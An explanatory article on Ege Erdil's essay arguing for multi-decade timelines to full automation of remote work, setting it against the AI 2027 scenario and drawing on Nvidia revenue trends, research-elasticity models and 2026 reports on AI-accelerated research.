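# Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade AI timelines

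## The essay, its forecast and the forecasts it answers

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* is an essay by Ege Erdil, a forecaster who works mostly on the economics of artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published it in its newsletter on 26 April 2025. The essay forecasts when AI will fully automate remote work, meaning that it can do every task a person could do from a computer at home. Erdil's median estimate is about 20 years, so he thinks this is as likely as not to happen by around 2045. He gives it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

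People disagree about whether that forecast is slow. The essay mentions Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years. It also mentions the economist William Nordhaus, who still allowed for more than a century. Erdil writes that most people in the world would find 20 years aggressive. But most people in AI, including many of his colleagues at Epoch, had much shorter timelines, and he was writing for them.

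By the time the essay came out, Erdil and another Epoch researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, were launching a start-up, Mechanize. Its stated goal is to automate the work of every knowledge worker in the world, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). At the time of that article, Google was in talks to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff, and by November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. He expects explosive economic growth once AI has automated most work, but disagrees with other forecasters about when and how that will happen.

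The milestone leaves out physical work, so the forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. In an interview on 17 April 2025, Erdil complained that he could not ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick up a cup, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reminded him that the question was about remote work. Erdil agreed, but said that the systems of the day could not book a flight properly either. He expected them to manage that by the end of the year, but did not think it would mean much, because booking flights takes up only a small part of a travel agent's working time. He argued that people who expect automation soon picture jobs as simpler than they are.

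The essay makes three arguments:

- Revenue, the trend Erdil trusts most, points to full automation in a little under a decade if growth does not slow, and he expects it to slow.
- AI is unlikely to speed up its own development tenfold through better software alone, because research also needs real-world data and experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas rather than to serve customers.
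- AI will need far more computing power for ordinary work than its speed at writing or coding suggests, because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as arithmetic, are often easy for machines, and the reverse.

"Compute" in this debate means computing power. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or operations per second (FLOP/s), and they often express a stock of chips in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

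### The AI 2027 scenario

Erdil's example of a short timeline was *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story of the next few years by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published it three weeks earlier, on 3 April 2025. In it a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models above all to help with AI research. By early 2026 their help makes its algorithms improve 50% faster, so a week of work yields what would have taken a week and a half without AI. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply, and it runs 200,000 copies. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as with humans alone, because research needs more than coding. So OpenBrain uses the coders to build training exercises for skills AI still lacks, such as research taste,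 the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Then AI takes over the research too, each generation builds a better successor sooner, and during 2027 AI comes to outdo all humans at all tasks. Lifland said in Daniel Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that going from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, takes about a year.

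This story reaches the superhuman coder by extrapolating a trend. METR, an independent evaluator, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes with 50% reliability. On software tasks, the time horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* forecasts that the doublings will keep getting faster, and that in March 2027 AI will be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a person years.

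No comparable trend supports the scenario after March 2027. Programming is a small part of remote work, yet in the scenario AI masters all the rest by the end of the year. Hardware cannot explain that jump, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, so it has to come from better algorithms. AI has to find much better ones using roughly the chips that already exist, and those algorithms have to produce AI that finds the next ones even faster. This loop is called a software-only singularity. Without it, the scenario would still produce a superb AI programmer in 2027, but AI would master the remaining tasks only as fast as hardware, data and investment allow.

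This is why Erdil treats the loop as essential to most accounts of timelines much shorter than ten years. He believes in a different loop, in which AI does much of the economy's work and the proceeds pay for more chips, data and research. But that loop starts only after automation has spread widely, so it cannot make automation arrive sooner. He still described the disagreement this way in November 2026, when he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He said the main difference between them was how likely each thought the software-only singularity was. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20% chance over three years, and Kokotajlo more than half.

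Short timelines don't have to depend on the loop, though. Lifland recalls that when work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, so training it on those was most of what remained. If that is right, AI could take over remote work within a few years without a singularity. Besiroglu argued against this view in the April 2025 interview. He said the compute behind the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over about ten years, with roughly one big new capability for every three: game-playing, then language, then reasoning. He thought AI might still lack long-term coherence, independent action and a full grasp of images and sound, and that the world could afford perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and power plants took a sizeable share of economic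 output. At the old rate, that would produce about one more capability.

The count is loose because nobody has a rule for separating one capability from another. Patel also pointed out that reasoning had come from a small fraction of the total training compute. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, and that in 2015, without the huge language models it was later built on, it would have seemed out of reach. That is a fair reply about reasoning, but it does not settle whether independent action needs another such foundation or can use the existing one.

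The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimates that events have moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the group's forecasters would expect an "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The comparison covers only the period before the loop is supposed to take hold, so it supports the trend-based half of the scenario but provides little evidence about the other half. In a November 2025 note, the group explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

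### How Erdil's own median has moved

Erdil and Kokotajlo had argued about this in November 2023, in a three-hour written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. The dialogue was published as *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues). All three estimated how many years it would take before AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

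Much of the gap between 13 and 40 years came from doubt about method. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used models that estimate how much compute human-level AI would take and when the world will have that much. Erdil said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he thought such models were basically right. But he gave only a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that one of them had captured most of what mattered. If none had, he saw no other clear path to human-level AI and defaulted to much longer timescales. He also generally distrusted arguments with wild conclusions. Kokotajlo thought this distrust was a poor guide to truth compared with building models and debating them. In his 2025 essay, Erdil relies less on this general caution and tries to show from particular trends where the date should fall.

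In between, in March 2025, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett compared their timelines on a podcast for Epoch. Barnett thought his were close to the shortest at Epoch, and Erdil's the longest. Erdil's estimate had by then come down to about 30 years.

| Date | Source | Erdil's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Habryka and colleagues | 40 years (about 2063) | AI could replace 99% of the jobs then fully remote |
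| March 2025 | Erdil and Barnett | About 30 years (about 2055) | AI can do any job that could in principle be done remotely |
| 17 April 2025 | Patel | Around 2045 | A "drop-in remote worker" that can do literally everything that people can do remotely |
| 26 April 2025 | Erdil | About 20 years (about 2045) | Full automation of remote work |
| November 2026 | Patel | 2040 | "Full automation", not defined |

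The wording of the milestone shifts from row to row, but the first four are close enough to compare. The drop of ten years between March and April 2025 is harder to read. The essay does not mention the earlier figure, and Erdil had offered it in conversation with a "maybe" in front, so some of the change may be rounding. The first chapter of the April interview adds to the confusion with its heading, "AGI will take another 3 decades", when the date Erdil gives in it is two decades away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across the board.)

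The 2040 in the last row comes from Patel's written summary, which does not define "full automation". It could mean automation of remote work, as in the essay, or of all work, including physical work. If it means all work, Erdil's median for remote work would be 2040 or earlier, since all work cannot be automated before remote work is, and the change in his view could be larger. Either way, his median has moved at least five years earlier since the essay.

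Erdil told Barnett that he had changed his mind by March 2025 because AI's mathematical ability and the leading companies' revenue had both grown faster than he expected. He had thought AI would take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave the revenue much more weight, reasoning that few people earn their living by proving theorems and that progress had been far slower in the skills most jobs require, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change or doing simple tasks with reasonable competence.

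Barnett then raised a familiar objection, that if every revision shortens the timeline, the next one probably will too, and a forecaster who can see that coming should make the change now, or "update all the way". Erdil answered that he did not think Kokotajlo's timelines were right, and that he was not sure he had revised his own often enough to reveal a bias. Years earlier, before he knew much about AI, he might have said economic growth would take 200 years to reach 30% a year. Barnett suggested that the two of them had started from different assumptions and had been moving in the same direction in response to the same evidence, and Erdil thought that might be so.

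That was a reasonable answer when he had two or three figures to look back on. It is weaker now, because his median moved earlier again in April 2025 and again by November 2026, for a total shift of about 23 years in three years. However, the objection suggests only that his forecast should have been earlier, not how much earlier. Updating all the way could have meant agreeing with Barnett, whose median for the relevant capabilities was 10 to 15 years, or with Kokotajlo, and we cannot tell which from the revisions alone.

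### The size of the disagreement

In 2023, each of the three medians was about three times as many years away as the next shortest, and Erdil's was ten times as many years away as Kokotajlo's. That ratio has hardly narrowed. In Patel's summary of the 2026 debate, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, about one year away, and Erdil expects full automation in 2040, fourteen years away, though these are different milestones. Patel found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected, including that the world needs a plan for either case.

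The gap looks smaller when the forecasts are given as probabilities. In the online discussion of the essay, one critic put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 65 to 70%, compared with Erdil's 30%, and said they were in an important sense not far apart. The critic suspected a wider gap over the next three years, putting the chance at 25 to 30% and guessing that Erdil would put it very low. Another participant thought the medians still mattered in practice, because politics has much more time to affect whether anyone builds AGI if it is 20 years off rather than five.

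Erdil's forecast looks pessimistic only among people who debate AI timelines professionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have outstanding records at prediction. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This milestone is broader than Erdil's because it covers every kind of desk work and requires AI to beat strong professionals, but it is also more lenient because a tenth of the tasks can remain undone.

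The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, a rough calculation from the experts' median answers gives a 50% chance of arrival by the late 2050s.

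## Revenue trends as a guide to the date

People who expect full automation soon often argue that AI has improved enormously in five years and cannot have much left to learn. Erdil treats this as extrapolation and asks which trend is being extrapolated. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. Extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would put full automation a century or more away. He thinks people are extrapolating how impressive AI seems, and nobody knows how impressive it has to be before it can do every desk job.

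Revenue at least shows what customers will pay for. Erdil prefers to use the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to AI developers, big technology companies and other data-centre owners. An AI developer's revenue can also grow just because it takes customers from a rival, which affects Nvidia's revenue less because Nvidia supplies both.

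### The $20 trillion threshold

To get a date from the trend, Erdil needs a level of revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work, which he estimates from the wages people earn for that work. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Those jobs therefore pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil then uses his judgement to lower this to $20 trillion, because such jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

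Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2025 was $39.3 billion (NVIDIA, 2025), an annual rate of about $157 billion. That rate would have to grow 127-fold, or double seven times, to reach the threshold.

A chipmaker may not have to earn as much as the workers its chips replace. Employers who buy AI labour also pay for electricity, buildings and the AI company's profit, and some of the chips come from Nvidia's competitors, so Nvidia would receive only part of the $20 trillion. Automation also tends to make work cheaper. If AI did all the world's remote work for a quarter of today's wages, and employers bought no more of it than they do now, they would spend $5 trillion in total. Either effect could leave Nvidia's revenue far below the threshold even after AI had automated remote work.

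One reply to the point about price is that employers would probably buy much more of this work if it became cheap. Another is that if chips stayed scarce, their owners could charge close to what a human worker costs. Erdil also expects the first AI that can do all remote work to cost about as much as people, because of the computing power it will need. So far, price cuts have reduced AI companies' revenue only slightly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. But this is weak evidence about prices once AI can do whole jobs.

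Revenue may also lag behind Erdil's milestone, which concerns what AI can do. Revenue depends on what customers have adopted, and companies might take years to reorganise around AI that was already good enough. Chip sales can instead rise too early, because buyers order chips for demand they only expect.

### Exponential, linear and something in between

Erdil considers three curves for Nvidia's revenue. If it keeps growing exponentially, it will reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But he points out that growth since early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, had been closer to a straight line, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, revenue would take about 250 years to reach the $20 trillion threshold. Erdil finds an intermediate curve most plausible, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% on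 a straight line.

Erdil's example of a sudden slowdown is the dotcom boom. The combined revenue of the world's internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Growth then slowed tenfold. By 2025 the total was still below $10 trillion, and he counts at most two more doublings after inflation, compared with ten in the 1990s. This is only one case, but it shows that a decade of annual doubling doesn't guarantee another, and that an industry can stall far below $20 trillion.

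Erdil rejects the linear curve because he expects the loop between broad automation and investment to carry AI past the limits that stopped the dotcom boom. He and colleagues at Epoch AI had built this loop into GATE, an economic model they released in March 2025. In GATE, investment pays for computing power. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of that output funds further investment.

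This argument has a gap, because the loop starts only after automation has spread widely. If Nvidia's revenue followed the straight line, it would still be under $1.8 trillion after 20 years, about 9% of the threshold. He does not explain whether that would reflect enough automation to start the loop. If it didn't, the loop would be no reason to reject the straight line.

### How much slowdown the forecast needs

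Erdil writes that his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure of 30%, because any slowdown at all would put full automation multiple decades away. A rough calculation, which is not his, suggests that this is too strong. Suppose the first of the seven doublings takes a year, and the growth rate then falls by a share *s* with each doubling. Each doubling takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long as the one before, so the total number of years is:

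1 + 1/(1 − *s*) + 1/(1 − *s*)² + … + 1/(1 − *s*)⁶

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Date, counting from January 2025 | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7 | 2032 | 1 year |
| 10% | About 10 | 2034 | 1.9 years |
| 20% | About 15 | 2040 | 3.8 years |
| 25% | About 19 | 2044 | 5.6 years |
| 30% | About 26 | 2051 | 8.5 years |
| 50% (linear) | 127 | 2152 | 64 years |

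A slowdown of 10% per doubling adds only about three years, and the total reaches 20 years only if the slowdown is a little over 25%. The totals also depend on the starting pace. Nvidia's revenue had grown 78% over the previous year, a pace that doubles it in about 1.2 years. Starting from that pace makes every total a fifth longer, so the 20% case takes 18 years, but the 10% case still takes only about 12. The linear row is shorter than the 250 years above because it also assumes a faster start. At $20 billion a quarter, the first doubling takes nearly two years.

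The projected date also depends heavily on the price of AI labour. A threshold of $5 trillion instead of $20 trillion removes the last two doublings. Full automation would then arrive two years earlier on the exponential curve. On the 30% curve, it would arrive in under 12 years instead of 26, even with the slowdown Erdil expects.

### Nvidia's revenue since the essay

The next table compares Nvidia's annualized revenue (each quarter's revenue times four) with the three curves. All three curves start at $157 billion in January 2025, and the first two double in the first year. The revenue figures for the quarters to October 2025 and January 2026 come from NVIDIA (2026), the figure for the quarter to April comes from TelecomTV's *Nvidia announces financial results for first quarter fiscal 2027* (2026), and the last two come from NVIDIA's November 2026 results.

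| Quarter ending | Revenue, $ billion | Annualized | Exponential | Intermediate (30%) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 228 | 265 | 265 | 217 |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 273 | 315 | 315 | 237 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 326 | 374 | 355 | 257 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 385 | 445 | 401 | 277 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 463 | 529 | 453 | 297 |

Nvidia's revenue has clearly outgrown the linear curve. Annualized revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter, almost four times the $20 billion that Erdil had observed. Choosing between the other two curves is harder. Revenue in October 2026 is close to the intermediate curve, but growth on that curve should have slowed to about 62% a year by then, whereas Nvidia's revenue had grown 103%. Growth slowed from 114% in the financial year ending January 2025 to 65% in the next, then sped up again. Since January 2025, revenue has doubled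 about every 13 months on average. At that pace, seven doublings take just under eight years, as on Erdil's exponential curve.

Nvidia's own forecast suggests that growth will slow again. The company expects about $130 billion in revenue in the quarter to January 2027, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this quarter has an extra week and that the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Revenue per week would be only 4% higher than in the previous quarter, after four quarters of 18 to 20% growth. The forecast may be cautious, since Nvidia predicted $78 billion for the quarter to April 2026 and took in $81.6 billion. If Nvidia beats the new forecast by the same percentage, revenue per week would still grow by only about 9%.

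The date comes much earlier if the slowdown starts later. If Nvidia's revenue doubles once more over the year from October 2026, and growth only then begins to fall by 30% per doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion around the end of 2040 instead of in 2051. Erdil's latest median is also 2040, although he may have arrived at it some other way.

### What AI companies earn, and who pays for the chips

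Erdil had already been wrong once about revenue growth slowing down. In the 2023 dialogue, he guessed that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. In March 2025, he told Barnett he thought that would happen in 2028 or 2029, and that OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer seemed implausible. He said he had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger. A month later, he predicted much the same slowdown for Nvidia.

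Anthropic passed the lower figure within three years. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Nolan reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed, though, from 144% to 47%. In November the company gave a run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of $81 billion, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The run rate had been about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to company figures that Willison (2026) collected.

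OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The stop was abrupt, since Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. But two months is a short time, and part of the cause was a poorly received model, which is more a problem for OpenAI than for AI as a whole.

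Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, told Patel in April 2025 how much revenue would change his mind. He said it would not be a big surprise if OpenAI made $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40% chance, but about $500 billion would make him revise his views a lot. OpenAI is at a tenth of that, and even with Anthropic's run rate added, the total is about a quarter. In the same conversation, Erdil compared AI to oil, saying that people pay trillions of dollars for oil but that doesn't mean it is about to transform the world economy. The comparison is also a problem for his own method, because it implies that even $20 trillion of revenue would not prove that AI could do all remote work.

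The two companies' combined run rate is about $131 billion, while Nvidia's annualized revenue is $463 billion. The comparison is loose, since Nvidia has many other customers, some of which use the chips for their own products. But AI companies do not yet earn enough to pay for all these chips, so much of the money comes from investors, lenders and the profits of older businesses. Some comes from Nvidia itself, which has invested in Anthropic. Nvidia's revenue therefore partly reflects confidence in future AI income.

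That confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. Forlini writes that OpenAI had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target and valuation, and that it expected to use up $45 billion of cash during the year. On 4 December, news about OpenAI's revenue helped push down AI stocks, and Nvidia's shares fell 8%. Investors also worried that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for some data-centre developers. Anthropic, however, raised $81 billion when it went public in November and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. OpenAI still had $130 billion on its balance sheet. None of this has yet appeared in Nvidia's reported revenue. If financing does become scarce, chip sales could fall even while AI keeps improving, and the revenue trend would then make full automation look further away than it was.

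### The same kind of evidence, with a much earlier date

Revenue trends do not always point to late dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue to its methods for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses the leading AI developer's revenue, not Nvidia's, and relates it to capability, measured by an index of benchmark results. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index rises about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and assumed a five- to sevenfold increase each year.

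The other two methods use time horizons and "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo, for example, put the uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 takes a little over four doublings, which gives a date of May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates. The final medians, which also include the forecasters' own judgement, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland still gave a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. All the dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

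The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. They also note that revenue depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Most of the difference from Erdil's date comes from the milestone, since automating coding requires a much smaller market than automating all remote work. In the discussion of the earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the group's forecasters suggested watching for the point when AI coding revenue seems about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. This is Erdil's wage-bill test, applied to one occupation. The growth rates also differ. Erdil started from revenue that roughly doubled each year. If Anthropic kept up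 its third-quarter growth for a year, its revenue would multiply by about 4.6, which is already slightly below the range the AI Futures Project assumed in August.

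## Whether AI can speed up its own research without more hardware

A software-only singularity would make revenue a poor guide to when AI will be able to do all remote work, because AI could reach that point before anyone had time to sell much of that work. Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that such a singularity will happen. The first is that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about experiments, so he expects automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. If both are automated at the same time, automated AI research cannot make the automation of remote work come sooner.

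Erdil's second reason is that research needs data and compute for experiments. He expects that if a company had vastly more thinking available but the same chips, the shortage of chips and data would probably stop the loop in which AI speeds up its own research.

The third point concerns how researchers measure software progress. They often treat better software as a multiplier on compute, so that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of chips, at any scale. Erdil has worked on such estimates himself and thinks this is misleading. Most important software advances seem to work only in large training runs. Past software progress also happened while compute was growing fast, and it might not continue at the same rate if that growth stopped.

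Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He calls his own arguments "not very strong" and says that if they fail, a singularity is about as likely as not. But he seems to trust the arguments more than that phrase implies. If the chance is 50% when they fail and close to zero otherwise, 10% overall means only a 20% chance that they fail.

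### A formula for research output

Economists have a standard formula for the second argument. Let *L* be research labour, human or AI, *C* experimental compute and *Y* the rate of research output, all measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1. If labour and compute carry equal weight, then:

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(L × C).

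Suppose AI supplies a thousand times today's labour and compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ ÷ 1,000 + ½), or just under 2, so research goes almost twice as fast. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and output is (½ × √1,000 + ½)², so research goes about 266 times as fast.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labour | The same, with compute doubled | Limit with unlimited labour and today's compute |
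|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 15 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 45 | None |
| 2 | 266 | 273 | None |

Erdil's definition allows compute to double, and if it does, an elasticity of about 0.73 is enough for a thousandfold rise in labour to produce a tenfold speed-up. So the event he thinks unlikely can still happen even if labour and compute are complements, as he believes. The limit in the first row also depends on the equal weights, and would be 4 if compute had a quarter of the weight instead of half.

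The table shows a single jump in output, but a singularity requires each software improvement to add enough effective labour to find the next one, even though the easiest ideas are found first. With an elasticity below 1, output must eventually reach the limit set by fixed hardware, though it could grow a great deal first.

### What the elasticity might be

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to the compute argument. He argued that low elasticities from ordinary industries are weak evidence about AI research, because economists estimated them from far smaller changes in the mix of labour and machines. He added that very capable AI researchers could get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale or stopping them early.

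Davidson also answered the point about scale. The largest training runs have grown faster than companies' total compute, so companies can run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress has not obviously slowed. This counts against the strongest version of Erdil's claim. But the number of researchers grew over the same years, which could have hidden a slowdown.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity directly in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research compute as the input, the elasticity was about 2.6, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the best current models, the estimate fell to about zero, which makes the two almost perfect complements. The data come from only four companies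 and cannot establish which measure is right. That depends on whether useful experiments have to be large, which is Erdil's third point.

In the online discussion of Erdil's essay, one critic imagined a world where the smartest person was only as clever as today's median person and every brain ran 50 times slower. The critic thought technology would surely advance much more slowly there, so AIs much smarter and faster than people should speed it up. Another participant pointed out that slowing everyone would also slow the engineers who make chips, so a fair test would slow only the AI researchers.

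Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's "Slow corporations" argument (2025) makes that correction. They imagined a company with as much compute as a normal AI company uses in a year, but with only a week to use it and with fewer and less able researchers. They argued that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress than a normal one should also expect a company with many very fast automated researchers to make much more.

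One possible reply is that, under the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour fiftyfold cuts output about 25-fold, but raising labour fiftyfold only doubles output. A participant in the earlier discussion had anticipated this reply and asked why today's ratio of labour to compute should happen to be so close to the point where more labour stops helping.

The balance between labour and compute may not be a coincidence, because companies choose the ratio. If the two are complements, a company with far too much of either wastes money, so it will tend to buy them in proportions that keep both useful. This defends Erdil's position reasonably well for the number of researchers, but less well for their quality, because a researcher who picks much better experiments gets more out of every chip, which is like having more compute.

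The critic also thought Erdil had overlooked speed. Erdil does not expect AI to be much faster than people when it can first do all remote work. But customers can already pay extra to run AI models more than ten times faster. If speed is valuable in research, companies will buy it there first, long before they automate ordinary office jobs.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Until 2026 there was little direct evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven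 weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

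Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of what is missing bears directly on Erdil's second argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had appeared that would stop progress from accelerating further. But he adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

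The AI Futures Project responded five days later with much earlier forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also estimate a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a milestone similar to Erdil's.

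Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |

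The earliest date is the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4%, so keeping only the runs that match relies on a small and unusual part of its predictions. A surprise this large could also mean that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also cite a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens, which Erdil doubts.

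### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute. Agents did very little high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

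OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. An episode in August gives some support to the second point. New security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and the compute allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, because they quickly moved other models' training and experiments onto them, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

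The agents had improved by October, according to a second OpenAI report, published on 18 November and covered in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Without anyone stepping in, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The success rate also varied a lot by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

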